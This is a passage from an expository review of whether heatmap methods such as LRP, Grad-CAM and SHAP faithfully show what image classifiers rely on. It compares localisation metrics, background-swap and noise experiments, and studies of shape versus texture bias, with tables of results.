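In one experiment, researchers trained 100 networks on photographs of similar bird species, with planted watermarks, blurring, noise, or changes in brightness or hue. Of these networks, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all of the heatmap's scores should then lie in the planted area, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its scores there on average when the area covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. Sensitivity analysis did worse, and LRP wasn't tested.

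This is stronger evidence of failure than a mosaic can provide, because the network had nothing else to rely on. The pictures were also real photographs. But random labels remove the competition between object and shortcut found in an ordinary dataset, so we can't tell from this result how well a heatmap would divide its scores when a network uses both the boat and the water.

Developers still use planted patches to check new methods. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) look for groups of pixels that jointly affect the class score, and use a separate segmentation model to keep each group within one region. That model could make the heatmaps follow objects even when the classifier doesn't use them, so the paper includes a test on DecoyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with grey corner patches whose shade matches the label during training. It reports that the method still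 responds to such shortcuts. The check is useful, but the digits also predict the labels, so it doesn't guarantee that the classifier uses the patches. Zhou and colleagues get that guarantee by reassigning labels.

*AttributionLab* (2023) goes further by making both the data and the network synthetic. The paper acknowledges that this setup looks primitive compared with real datasets and trained networks, and recommends it as a laboratory check before anyone uses a method in practice. If a method fails, the result is informative because the cause is easier to trace. Passing is weaker evidence, since a method may work on a simple network but not on one with millions of learned weights.

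These tests have a gap for newer transformers. The August 2026 comparison by Nishankar and colleagues uses natural photographs, for which nobody knows the right heatmap. Of the known-answer benchmarks it lists, CLEVR-XAI and the disconnected grids cover only convolutional networks, and FunnyBirds adds only a standard vision transformer. The comparison also found that rankings of heatmap methods on convolutional networks don't carry over reliably to transformers, so LRP's lead on CLEVR-XAI is weak evidence of how it would rank on designs such as Swin.

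## How much of a heatmap falls on the object and its outline

Nobody knows in advance which pixels of an ordinary photograph a classifier will use, but many photographs are annotated with the object's location. Researchers have therefore measured how much of a heatmap falls on the object. A high share may mean that the classifier uses the object, or even its shape, as some have concluded, but it can also come from the heatmap method or from photographers' habit of putting the object in the middle.

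### Cups, volcanoes and animal faces

The idea that heatmaps reveal a reliance on shape comes partly from single pictures. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, computed heatmaps for two ImageNet photographs that the deep convolutional network GoogLeNet had classified correctly. They concluded from the LRP map of a coffee cup that the network had picked out the cup's elliptical shape, and they took the LRP map of a volcano as a sign that the mountain's shape counted as evidence. The sensitivity maps were noisier and gave high scores to plain sky.

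As with the empty street in the scooter picture, these scores don't mean the network treats sky as evidence for the class. Samek and colleagues also show a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers, where sensitivity analysis marks the flowers and LRP marks the red comb and wattle. The share of a sensitivity map that falls outside the object is therefore a poor measure of how much context a network uses, even if every derivative is correct.

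The LRP maps also don't fully support the interpretations drawn from them. The cup's map shows that pixels along the ellipse received relevance, but not whether the network needed those pixels to be arranged in an ellipse.

Other heatmaps of the same network highlighted faces rather than overall shape. In 2016, Samek and colleagues compared GoogLeNet with CaffeNet, an older network with fewer layers, on pictures of animals. GoogLeNet's LRP maps were much sparser and concentrated on the face. The researchers saw this in many pictures and suggested that the useful information is often in the animal's face, not in its body shape or fur. Both readings could be right, because objects such as cups have no face, but they don't show that the network generally relies on outlines.

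### Sheep, boats and the outside-inside ratio

*Analyzing Classifiers*, a larger 2016 study by Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, compared two very different classifiers on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC 2007. One was CaffeNet, further trained on Pascal images. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that measures many small patches of the image, records how they differ from a set of typical patches, and averages the results over the image. A linear classifier then takes these averages as input. Lapuschkin and colleagues extended LRP to these steps.

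CaffeNet had an overall mean average precision of about 72%, compared with 60% for Fisher vectors. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain a class above those that don't. For sheep, CaffeNet led by about 25 percentage points. In two example pictures, the Fisher vector maps marked the wool, gave some positive relevance to the grass and gave negative relevance to a human face. CaffeNet's maps put much of their relevance on the border of the sheep and none on the grass, the face or the wool. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that CaffeNet was better at recognising sheep mostly because it could represent their exact shape.

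For boats, the accuracies were much closer, at 77% and 71%, but the heatmaps again differed. CaffeNet's relevance lay mostly on the boat, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly on the water below it. In heatmaps averaged over many boat pictures, CaffeNet's were brightest in the middle, where the boat usually is, and the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest at the bottom. Lapuschkin and colleagues predicted that the Fisher vector classifier would do much worse on boats out of the water, but didn't test this.

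They also measured the use of context for every class. If $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the pixels inside and outside the box around the object, their outside-inside ratio is

$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{p \in P_{\text{out}}} R_p}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p \in P_{\text{in}}} R_p}$$

where $R_p$ is the positive relevance of pixel $p$. The ratio compares averages per pixel, so it is 1 for a map that spreads its relevance evenly. Suppose a box covers 25% of the image and contains 60% of the relevance. The inside average is 0.60/0.25 = 2.4 and the outside average is 0.40/0.75 ≈ 0.53, so the ratio is 0.22. That sounds like very little context, although 40% of the relevance lies outside the box.

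Some of their results were:

| Class | Fisher vectors | CaffeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Bird | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The differences between classes mostly make sense. Water helps to identify boats, and sky helps to identify aeroplanes. A street doesn't help to tell a car from a motorbike or a bicycle, and the ratios for all three are low. Chairs and sofas both typically appear in furnished rooms, yet both classifiers have fairly high ratios for them. CaffeNet has its highest ratios for these two classes, which are also the only two for which it was no more accurate than Fisher vectors, give or take a percentage point.

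Lapuschkin and colleagues' conclusion that deep networks rely on the object is plausible for most of these classes, but their claim that the networks ignore its context is too strong. If the box covers a quarter of the picture, CaffeNet's ratio of 0.28 for boats means that about 46% of the relevance lies outside the box. For chairs, the figure is 67%. CaffeNet also had a higher ratio than Fisher vectors in 8 of the 20 classes.

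The ratio can also fail to reveal a small shortcut. The Fisher vector classifier's ratio for horses was an unremarkable 0.40, although the classifier relied heavily on a copyright tag in the corner of the pictures.

Another weakness of the comparison between the classifiers is that their heatmaps were calculated differently. For Fisher vectors, LRP spreads each patch's relevance evenly over the patch, which blurs the map and would make a thin outline hard to see. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, adds that these maps used the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 100$ because it did best in a removal test, even though it doesn't conserve relevance. Blurring alone is unlikely to explain the large difference for boats, since the relevance sat on the water and not just around the hull, but the contrast between wool and outline is less secure.

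By the same kind of measure, GoogLeNet used less context on ImageNet than two shallower networks. It also reacted least to an irrelevant edge between dark trees and the sky. All three networks appeared to use more context than CaffeNet had on Pascal VOC. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected the images and found that many ImageNet bounding boxes cover much less of the object than Pascal boxes do, so part of this apparent context was the object itself.

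### One network under several propagation rules

The ratio also depends on the propagation rule. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, tested whether composites localise objects better than a single rule used in every layer. They used VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and CaffeNet on about 10,000 Pascal images. Their measures were

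$$\mu_{\text{in}} = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu_{\text{in}} \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{in}}$ is the positive relevance inside the box, $R_{\text{tot}}$ is the total positive relevance, and $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are the areas of the box and the image. The second measure gives more weight to small objects. The heatmap in the worked example scores 0.60 on the first measure and 2.4 on the second, while relevance spread evenly over the image would score 0.25 and 1.

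Composites localised objects and distinguished between classes better than a single rule applied to the whole network. In a picture of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat, the basic rule and the alpha-beta rule, when used alone, each marked much the same areas for both classes, while a composite separated the two animals. Spreading relevance evenly in the lower layers, called the flat rule, again made the maps coarser. The "tiger cat" map showed the pattern of the fur without the flat rule, but only the general area of the cat when the rule was used in all the convolutional and pooling layers.

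Good localisation counts in a heatmap's favour only if the network mainly uses the object, so they checked whether it does. They replaced either the object's box or everything outside it with the average colour and measured how far the class score fell. Covering the object lowered the score more, and the difference was clearest for small objects, even though covering them hid far less of the image than covering the background did. This is better evidence than any heatmap that the two networks rely mostly on what is inside the box. But the box also contains some background, and the context outside it may still have affected the score. The results are also averaged by object size, so they can't show whether the network relied on the object in any particular picture.

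Pet photographs give a more precise comparison of the rules. In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri ran VGG-16 on 200 photographs of cats and dogs with annotated outlines and measured the share of each heatmap, ignoring signs, that fell on the animal. They also ran a removal test on 200 other photographs. It blurred 16-by-16-pixel patches in order of relevance, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and measured the area between the two curves. Higher is better in both columns:

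| Propagation rule | Share on the animal | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 0.855 | 0.431 |
| Sinkhorn, with negative contributions | 0.820 | 0.427 |
| z-plus | 0.816 | 0.431 |
| Alpha-beta, weights set by each neuron's activation | 0.785 | 0.419 |
| Basic | 0.736 | 0.053 |
| Sinkhorn | 0.642 | 0.329 |
| Random map | 0.577 | −0.001 |

The animals fill 58% of the average picture, so a random map already scores 0.577. Roughly converting the scores to outside-inside ratios, with the outline in place of a box, gives about 0.23 for the alpha-beta rule, 0.49 for the basic rule and 0.76 for the Sinkhorn rule. On Pascal VOC, CaffeNet's ratios were 0.21 for cats and 0.68 for chairs. Changing the rule can therefore change a network's apparent use of context as much as switching from cats to chairs, even though the network and its predictions stay the same.

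The table also shows that a method can do better than another on localisation but worse on faithfulness. The basic rule puts more of its map on the animal than the Sinkhorn rule does, but it did far worse at finding the regions whose removal changes the prediction, with a removal score barely better than a random map's. This doesn't prove that the Sinkhorn maps are more faithful, because the removal test used different photographs and has its own weaknesses.

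Good localisation doesn't show that a map explains the choice of class either. Z-plus and all the other rules here except the basic one gave nearly the same map for the two highest-scoring classes, so a map for the wrong breed of dog would presumably fall on the dog just as well.

### Boxes and exact outlines on eight networks

The August 2026 comparison by Nishankar and colleagues shows how much depends on the annotation. They applied 13 methods to 1,000 ImageNet-S photographs and eight networks: ResNet-50, the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16, and six newer designs, namely Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT-v2 and two sizes of EfficientViT. Besides methods already described, the 13 included:

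- GradientSHAP, a gradient-based relative of SHAP.
- Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location separately.
- Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers.
- LIME, which hides regions of the image at random and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses.

The first measure was the pointing game, which counts how often the heatmap's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box around the object. A high score is very easy to get. The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a random pixel lands inside the box about 60% of the time. The objects also tend to be central, so any compact map that peaks near the middle will score close to 1.00, regardless of what the network uses.

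The second measure is the share of the whole map that falls inside the object's exact outline. The outlines cover only 18% of the image on average, less than a third of the area of the boxes, so most of a typical box is background. Nishankar and colleagues computed this share for six of the methods. Each cell below gives the pointing-game score, then the share inside the outline:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
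|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 / 0.44 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
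| Random map | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 |

On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's peak was inside the box every time, but only about half of the map lay on the object. The highest share on any of the eight networks was 0.60, for Grad-CAM on MaxViT-S. Grad-CAM clearly scores best on most networks when the methods are judged by boxes, but VarGrad equals or beats it on five of the eight when they are judged by outlines.

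Sensitivity analysis does poorly or passably depending on the measure. On ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, its peak lands in the box hardly more often than a random pixel would. But the peak is only one point in a noisy map, and 0.30 and 0.29 of the map's scores fall on the object, well above the 0.18 expected by chance. The two measures disagree even more for Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16, where the peak misses the box more often than a random pixel would, but 0.44 of the map falls inside the outline.

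We can't read the use of context directly from these numbers, because they depend on the heatmap method. Grad-CAM, with 0.27 on the object, suggests that EfficientViT-B2 relies mostly on the background, while VarGrad, with 0.57, suggests that the same network relies mostly on the object. Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure to EfficientViT's form of attention, which lets every location in the last feature map draw on the whole image. A location in that map then no longer corresponds closely to the same place in the photograph, and Grad-CAM depends on that correspondence. In a check on 20 images, the activations in EfficientViT's last feature map varied only about half as much from place to place as those in Swin's.

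Pointing-game rankings of the heatmap methods had an average correlation of 0.35 between networks, where 1 would mean the same order. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the correlation was only 0.17. With just eight networks, there was too little data to establish much about individual methods statistically. The only firm result for localisation was that SmoothGrad did better than sensitivity analysis and gradient times input.

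The benchmark provides little evidence about LRP. It omits standard LRP because the software rejected layers in the newer networks. It reports AttnLRP scores only for ViT-B/16, where the map's peak fell inside the box 83% of the time, less often than for Grad-CAM, LIME and SmoothGrad. That score is weak evidence because the pointing game reveals so little, and Nishankar and colleagues didn't compute the share of AttnLRP's map inside the outline.

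The benchmark's other measures don't show which maps to trust. Attention rollout was the most stable method under small changes to the image, but its maps were nearly flat, and their peak fell inside the box about as often as a random pixel would. VarGrad, which did well on outlines, was extremely unstable on Swin-B, although a handful of images may account for most of that. The main faithfulness measure barely separated the methods, and a second one changed sign between networks, from 0.229 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 to −0.093 on MaxViT-S. So the benchmark can't establish whether the maps that fall on the object are more faithful.

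More basically, localisation doesn't measure faithfulness. A program that finds objects in photographs could produce a map with 100% of its scores inside the outline without running the classifier, and a faithful heatmap can score badly, as in the example of the boat on water. Localisation is useful evidence about a heatmap only when another test, such as covering parts of the image, has already established that the network uses the object.

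### What a bright outline can mean

The share of a heatmap that falls inside an object's outline doesn't show whether the map fills the object or traces its edge. A map that traces the edge makes people think the model uses shape, but it has at least three possible explanations.

A heatmap that follows an object's outline could come from a network that uses the shape, meaning the arrangement of the edges as a whole, or from one that uses short pieces of edge regardless of how they fit together. Suppose a classifier scans the image for short vertical edges and adds one point for each. A white sail against a dark sky might contain 40 of them, all on its outline. LRP would place all the relevance along the outline, so the heatmap would look like a drawing of a sail, but the classifier has no way of representing one. If someone cut the outline into short pieces and scattered them across the sky,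 the classifier would still find 40 edges and give the same score.

Real networks can come close to this. BagNet, the patch-by-patch network from the removal tests, classifies most ImageNet photographs correctly without using how the patches are arranged.

The outline may also come from the heatmap method. The comparison with an edge detector showed that some methods trace edges even when the network has learned nothing. In LRP, the rules in the lower layers largely determine the fine lines. The Sinkhorn rule is an extreme case. According to Gibaru and Nyiri, its maps follow the edges and textures that the lower layers respond to, anywhere in the image, which helps to explain why so little of the map falls on the animal. By contrast, a Grad-CAM map of Swin-B has 7 by 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide, so it couldn't show an outline even if the network used only the outline.

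The relevance along the sheep's border could also arise because CaffeNet recognises the shape of a sheep, because it responds to the texture of wool meeting grass, or because the propagation rule favours strong edges. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that CaffeNet received low-resolution images in which the wool was hard to make out. That makes it less likely that the network used the texture, but it doesn't show whether the relevance comes from the sheep's shape or the propagation rule. Cue-conflict images, which combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, test more directly whether a network uses shape.

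Some heatmaps at least locate the evidence within the object. Gibaru and Nyiri separated the head from the body in 200 photographs of cats and dogs where both were clearly visible. The head covered a median of 21% of the picture and received a median of 51% of the pixel relevance under the z-plus rule. Per unit of area, it received 2.5 times as much as the body, and it received more than the body in 198 of the 200 photographs. With the alpha-beta rule whose weights depend on each neuron's activation, the head received 2.1 times as much per unit of area.

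This result, from a different network and a proper sample, agrees with the earlier impression that GoogLeNet concentrates on animal faces. It suggests VGG-16 recognises pets more by the face than by the outline of the whole body. But a face has more fine detail than a flank, and the z-plus rule may favour detail regardless of how the network uses it. Gibaru and Nyiri state that these shares describe how the chosen rule divides the score and aren't a causal test.

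The background took up 49% of the picture but received only 18% of the class score under z-plus and 23% under the other rule.

### Adding what to where

A heatmap shows only where the evidence is. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) give the example of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. Its LRP map is brightest on the head, around a black eye and a red stripe. The network could be using the colour of these features, their shape or both. Maps for other birds also nearly always highlight the head or upper body, so they hardly help to tell species apart. In another of their examples, a network estimates age from photographs of faces. For three people of different ages, the heatmap marks the area around the eyes, although the network seems to use large, round irises in a child and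 wrinkles in an old person.

Their method, concept relevance propagation, splits an LRP heatmap into parts that each belong to one channel, meaning one of the feature maps in a hidden layer. It passes relevance down from the class score as usual until it reaches that layer. There it keeps the relevance of the chosen channel $c$, sets the rest to zero and continues to the pixels. With the matrices $Z$ from the proof about the z-plus rule, the map for the channel is

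$$R^{(0)}_c = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_l\, D_c\, R^{(l)}$$

where $R^{(l)}$ is the relevance in the hidden layer and $D_c$ is the matrix that zeroes every other channel. Because the operation is linear, the maps for all the channels add up to the ordinary heatmap. The total of each map is also that channel's contribution to the class score, apart from any relevance lost on the way down.

A second step is meant to show what the channel responds to. It searches a collection for the images in which the channel received the most relevance, and crops them to the parts that the channel's own map highlights. Achtibat and colleagues search by relevance because a channel can be strongly active in an image without affecting the prediction. For one channel of VGG-16, the search for the class "dog" returned patches of fur. In the dog picture they were explaining, this channel contributed more than one that responded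 to eyes. The ordinary heatmap didn't reveal this difference.

For the flicker, the largest contribution came from a channel whose example images showed dotted textures, and its map lay on the bird's spotted body. Another channel's examples were all red, and its map marked the stripe on the head and some red in the tail feathers. In this picture, the evidence seems to be mostly texture and colour, and it lies inside the bird. An ordinary localisation measure would therefore give a perfect score, which could also be read as support for the view that the network recognised the bird by its silhouette.

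The method can also reveal channels that combine an object with its context. One VGG-16 channel, which Achtibat and colleagues describe as "animal on branch", contributed to the label "bee-eater", a colourful bird. When they traced its relevance to lower layers, part went to channels for colourful feathers and part to channels for horizontal wood. It is hard to say whether such a channel represents the bird or its surroundings.

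Gibaru and Nyiri examine which channels carry the evidence from a given region. In their pet photographs, half of the evidence from the head passed through 24 of the 512 channels in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. Of the ten channels that carried the most evidence from the head, typically only three were also among the top ten for the body. The network therefore appears to treat the head and body as different features, and not just as parts of one large animal-shaped pattern.

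Concept relevance propagation has the same weaknesses as LRP. The channel maps depend on the propagation rules in the layers below, and their fine lines are no more reliable than those in an ordinary LRP map. The channel names are also a matter of judgement. Achtibat and colleagues chose names such as "red spot" by looking at the example images, and a channel can respond to several things that no short name covers. A set of red examples is good evidence that the channel responds to red, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies on the red to recognise a flicker. Testing that would require recolouring the bird and running the network again.

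## Experiments that change the background, the shape or the texture

Recolouring the flicker would test the network directly, without a heatmap. Researchers have run many experiments like this, mostly by changing an object's background or the appearance of its surface. The results depend on how the researchers alter the pictures, but not on a propagation rule or a baseline.

### Swapped backgrounds

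Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images per class. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. One version of the test set uses backgrounds from the same class, and a second uses backgrounds from a randomly chosen class. The difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how much a network depends on a suitable background. Comparing either version with the untouched photographs would be less fair, because cutting and pasting can lower accuracy too.

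The difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues couldn't explain why it was larger for the second group. Training with 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the difference by only 2.3 points, and using more images had no noticeable effect.

Some backgrounds mislead the network far more than a random one does. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst case, because it allows a search through many backgrounds for each object. The most effective insect background made the network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that weren't insects.

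Networks can also learn to classify many photographs from the background alone. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed classified 40% to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. This doesn't show whether a normally trained network uses the background.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that standard networks need the background for about 35% of images. They count an image if the network classifies the original correctly but misclassifies the object on a random background. The figure is probably too high, because a wrong background can cause errors on images that the network would classify correctly with no background.

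Training on random backgrounds reduces dependence on the background. A network trained this way was 17.3 points more accurate on random backgrounds than a normally trained one, but less accurate on the original photographs. Xiao and colleagues show heatmaps for two pictures, and this network's heatmaps also marked more of the object. The heatmaps and the behaviour changed in the same direction, but two pictures are very little evidence.

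### Noise on the object or the background

A gentler test leaves the whole scene in place and adds random noise to one part of it. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected object outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. They added noise either to the object or to the background, at seven strengths, and measured the relative foreground sensitivity:

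$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

Here $a_{\text{bg}}$ is the accuracy with noise on the background, $a_{\text{fg}}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar a$ is their average. The denominator is the largest possible difference for that average, so the RFS lies between −1 and 1. If accuracy is 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object, the RFS is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

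Noise on the object usually did more harm than noise on the background, but networks differed widely. ResNets trained adversarially, on images altered to fool the network, scored lowest. Contrastive training, in which a network learns to match different versions of the same image or images with captions, also lowered the score. As the noise grew stronger, transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object, while ResNets hardly changed.

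The class also mattered a great deal. Ships and birds had low scores across networks, and noise on the background often did more damage than noise on the ship or bird. It is therefore realistic to worry that a classifier recognizes a boat by the water around it.

Moayeri and colleagues also computed Grad-CAM maps for the same networks and measured how well the bright areas overlapped with the object. The average overlap was similar across networks and did not reveal the large differences that the noise test had found between some of them.

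But the Grad-CAM maps did help the researchers find plausible context features in the background. Images whose maps were unusually bright outside the object showed water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds. The maps were still a poor measure of how strongly each network depended on these features.

### Covering the object

Another approach is to hide the object and see whether the surroundings still produce its label. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, uses a property of many current classifiers to do this location by location. The last feature maps of these networks form a coarse grid, often 7 by 7. The network averages the activations over the grid, which is called global average pooling, and a final linear layer turns the averages into class scores. Because that layer is linear, applying it to each cell separately and averaging afterwards gives the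 same result:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_c(i)$$

$N$ is the number of cells and $S_c(i)$ is the score for class $c$ in cell $i$. Each cell therefore has its own prediction, and the cell scores account for the image's class score exactly.

Karjauv tested five networks on ImageNet photographs with boxes around the objects, first intact and then with the boxes covered. The table gives the percentage of images in which at least one background cell predicted the correct class:

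| Network | Object visible | Object covered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.5 | 28.7 |
| EfficientNet | 55.3 | 24.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2 | 34.7 |
| Swin | 89.2 | 35.8 |
| MaxViT | 90.3 | 37.9 |

The large drops for Swin and MaxViT suggest that attention carries information from the object into the background cells, so a bright cell over the water may contain evidence from the boat. The same kind of mixing seemed to make Grad-CAM's heatmaps misleading on EfficientViT.

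For some classes, the context alone can produce strong local evidence for the class. With the object covered, at least one background cell still predicted "basketball" in 98% of MaxViT's images and 96% of Swin's. The figures were the same for "bearskin", a tall fur hat worn by some soldiers. The cells that predicted these classes often lay on players and courts, or on military uniforms. A single cell doesn't decide the label of the whole image, so these figures don't show that the network would have classified the covered picture correctly.

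For other classes, covering the object made the background *more* likely to produce the label. With ResNet-50, the figure rose from 33.3% to 71.8% for the jacamar, a tropical bird, and from 33.3% to 66.7% for the garden spider. The model may treat foliage or a web as evidence for the animal, but normally give this evidence less weight when the animal is visible.

Karjauv checked this explanation on one picture of a garden spider. In the original, the cells on the web predicted "spider web". When a solid patch covered the spider, some of them switched to "garden spider". Karjauv then used an image generator to remove the spider and fill in the gap, and the cells predicted "spider web" again. Adding the same patch to this picture made some cells switch to "garden spider", whatever the patch's colour.

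So the patch, rather than the web alone, caused the change in that picture. One picture can't show whether the patch also caused the jacamar's rise from 33% to 72%, so that rise is only weak evidence that the network recognises jacamars by their habitat. Covering pixels can also add false evidence for a class, which is a problem for removal tests too.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

An object is fairly easy to separate from its background, but its shape and texture occupy the same pixels. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to create images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Style transfer keeps the contours of one picture and gives it the surface patterns of another. A network's label for the example image, "cat" or "elephant", shows whether it used the shape or the texture.

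The researchers made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 everyday categories. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Their score is the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ counts answers that match the shape and $n_t$ counts answers that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

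These results conflict with what some researchers had inferred from heatmaps. When shape and texture indicated different classes, both GoogLeNet and AlexNet classified by texture more often than by shape. Yet Samek and colleagues thought GoogLeNet had picked out the elliptical shape of a coffee cup, and the heatmaps for CaffeNet, which is almost the same network as AlexNet, traced the borders of sheep.

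The preference for texture depends on the training images and is not built into the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues also repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after the usual training. It also classified ordinary photographs fairly well. Its top five answers included the correct label 82.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% after the usual training.

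Classifying the repainted images required larger structures. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label in its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images, but only 10% of the repainted ones. Ordinary training therefore gives a network little reason to learn overall shape, because small patches already provide much of the information it needs to classify the images.

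### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this account in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They cite *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker and colleagues, 2018) among earlier work that pointed toward texture, but they mainly criticise the cue-conflict test. They object that its textures also contain colours and pieces of contour, and that the texture has more area because it covers the background as well as the object. They also note that the study's human participants answered by clicking silhouette-like icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

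Testing a network on conflicting cues also shows only which cue it follows, not how much its accuracy depends on each one. Burgert and colleagues therefore weaken one feature at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffle the pieces to disrupt global shape, or use a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape too. They reduce texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and remove colour by converting the image to greyscale.

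They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 images in the same 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a fraction of accuracy on the original images. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture but different training:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
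| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| EfficientNet | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Vision transformer | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Swin | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 28% with the finer shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture, and that modern training reduces this reliance.

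The alterations aren't equally strong, which weakens the comparison between columns. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both features could easily lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. Comparisons within a column are safer because every network sees the same images, but some training methods resemble the alterations and may prepare a network for them.

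The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when images were cut into nine large pieces and shuffled, which destroys an object's overall outline. This fits the view that the network doesn't need overall shape. Part of the remaining disagreement comes from different definitions. Burgert and colleagues classify an eye or the edge of a wheel as local shape, while Geirhos and colleagues' definition of texture includes small shapes if they repeat, as in a picture full of bottles. Most plausibly, older convolutional networks depend much more on medium-sized parts and surface detail than on the complete outline.

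Which features a network relies on also depends on the type of image. In the same study, networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

### A benchmark without conflicts

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, raises further objections to the cue-conflict test. Many of the test's images are hard to recognise. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, not just the 16 categories, they matched the shape on average only 4% of the time and the texture 21%. People also disagreed about the textures. Their agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

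Shape bias is a ratio, so it also doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that matches the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that matches them in 80% and 20%. Shape bias can rise just because the network has become worse at recognising textures.

Kim and colleagues replace the mixed images with 6,000 separate ones, half showing only a shape and half only a texture. They use ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as brain coral. For each cue, they average the reciprocal rank of the correct label:

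$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

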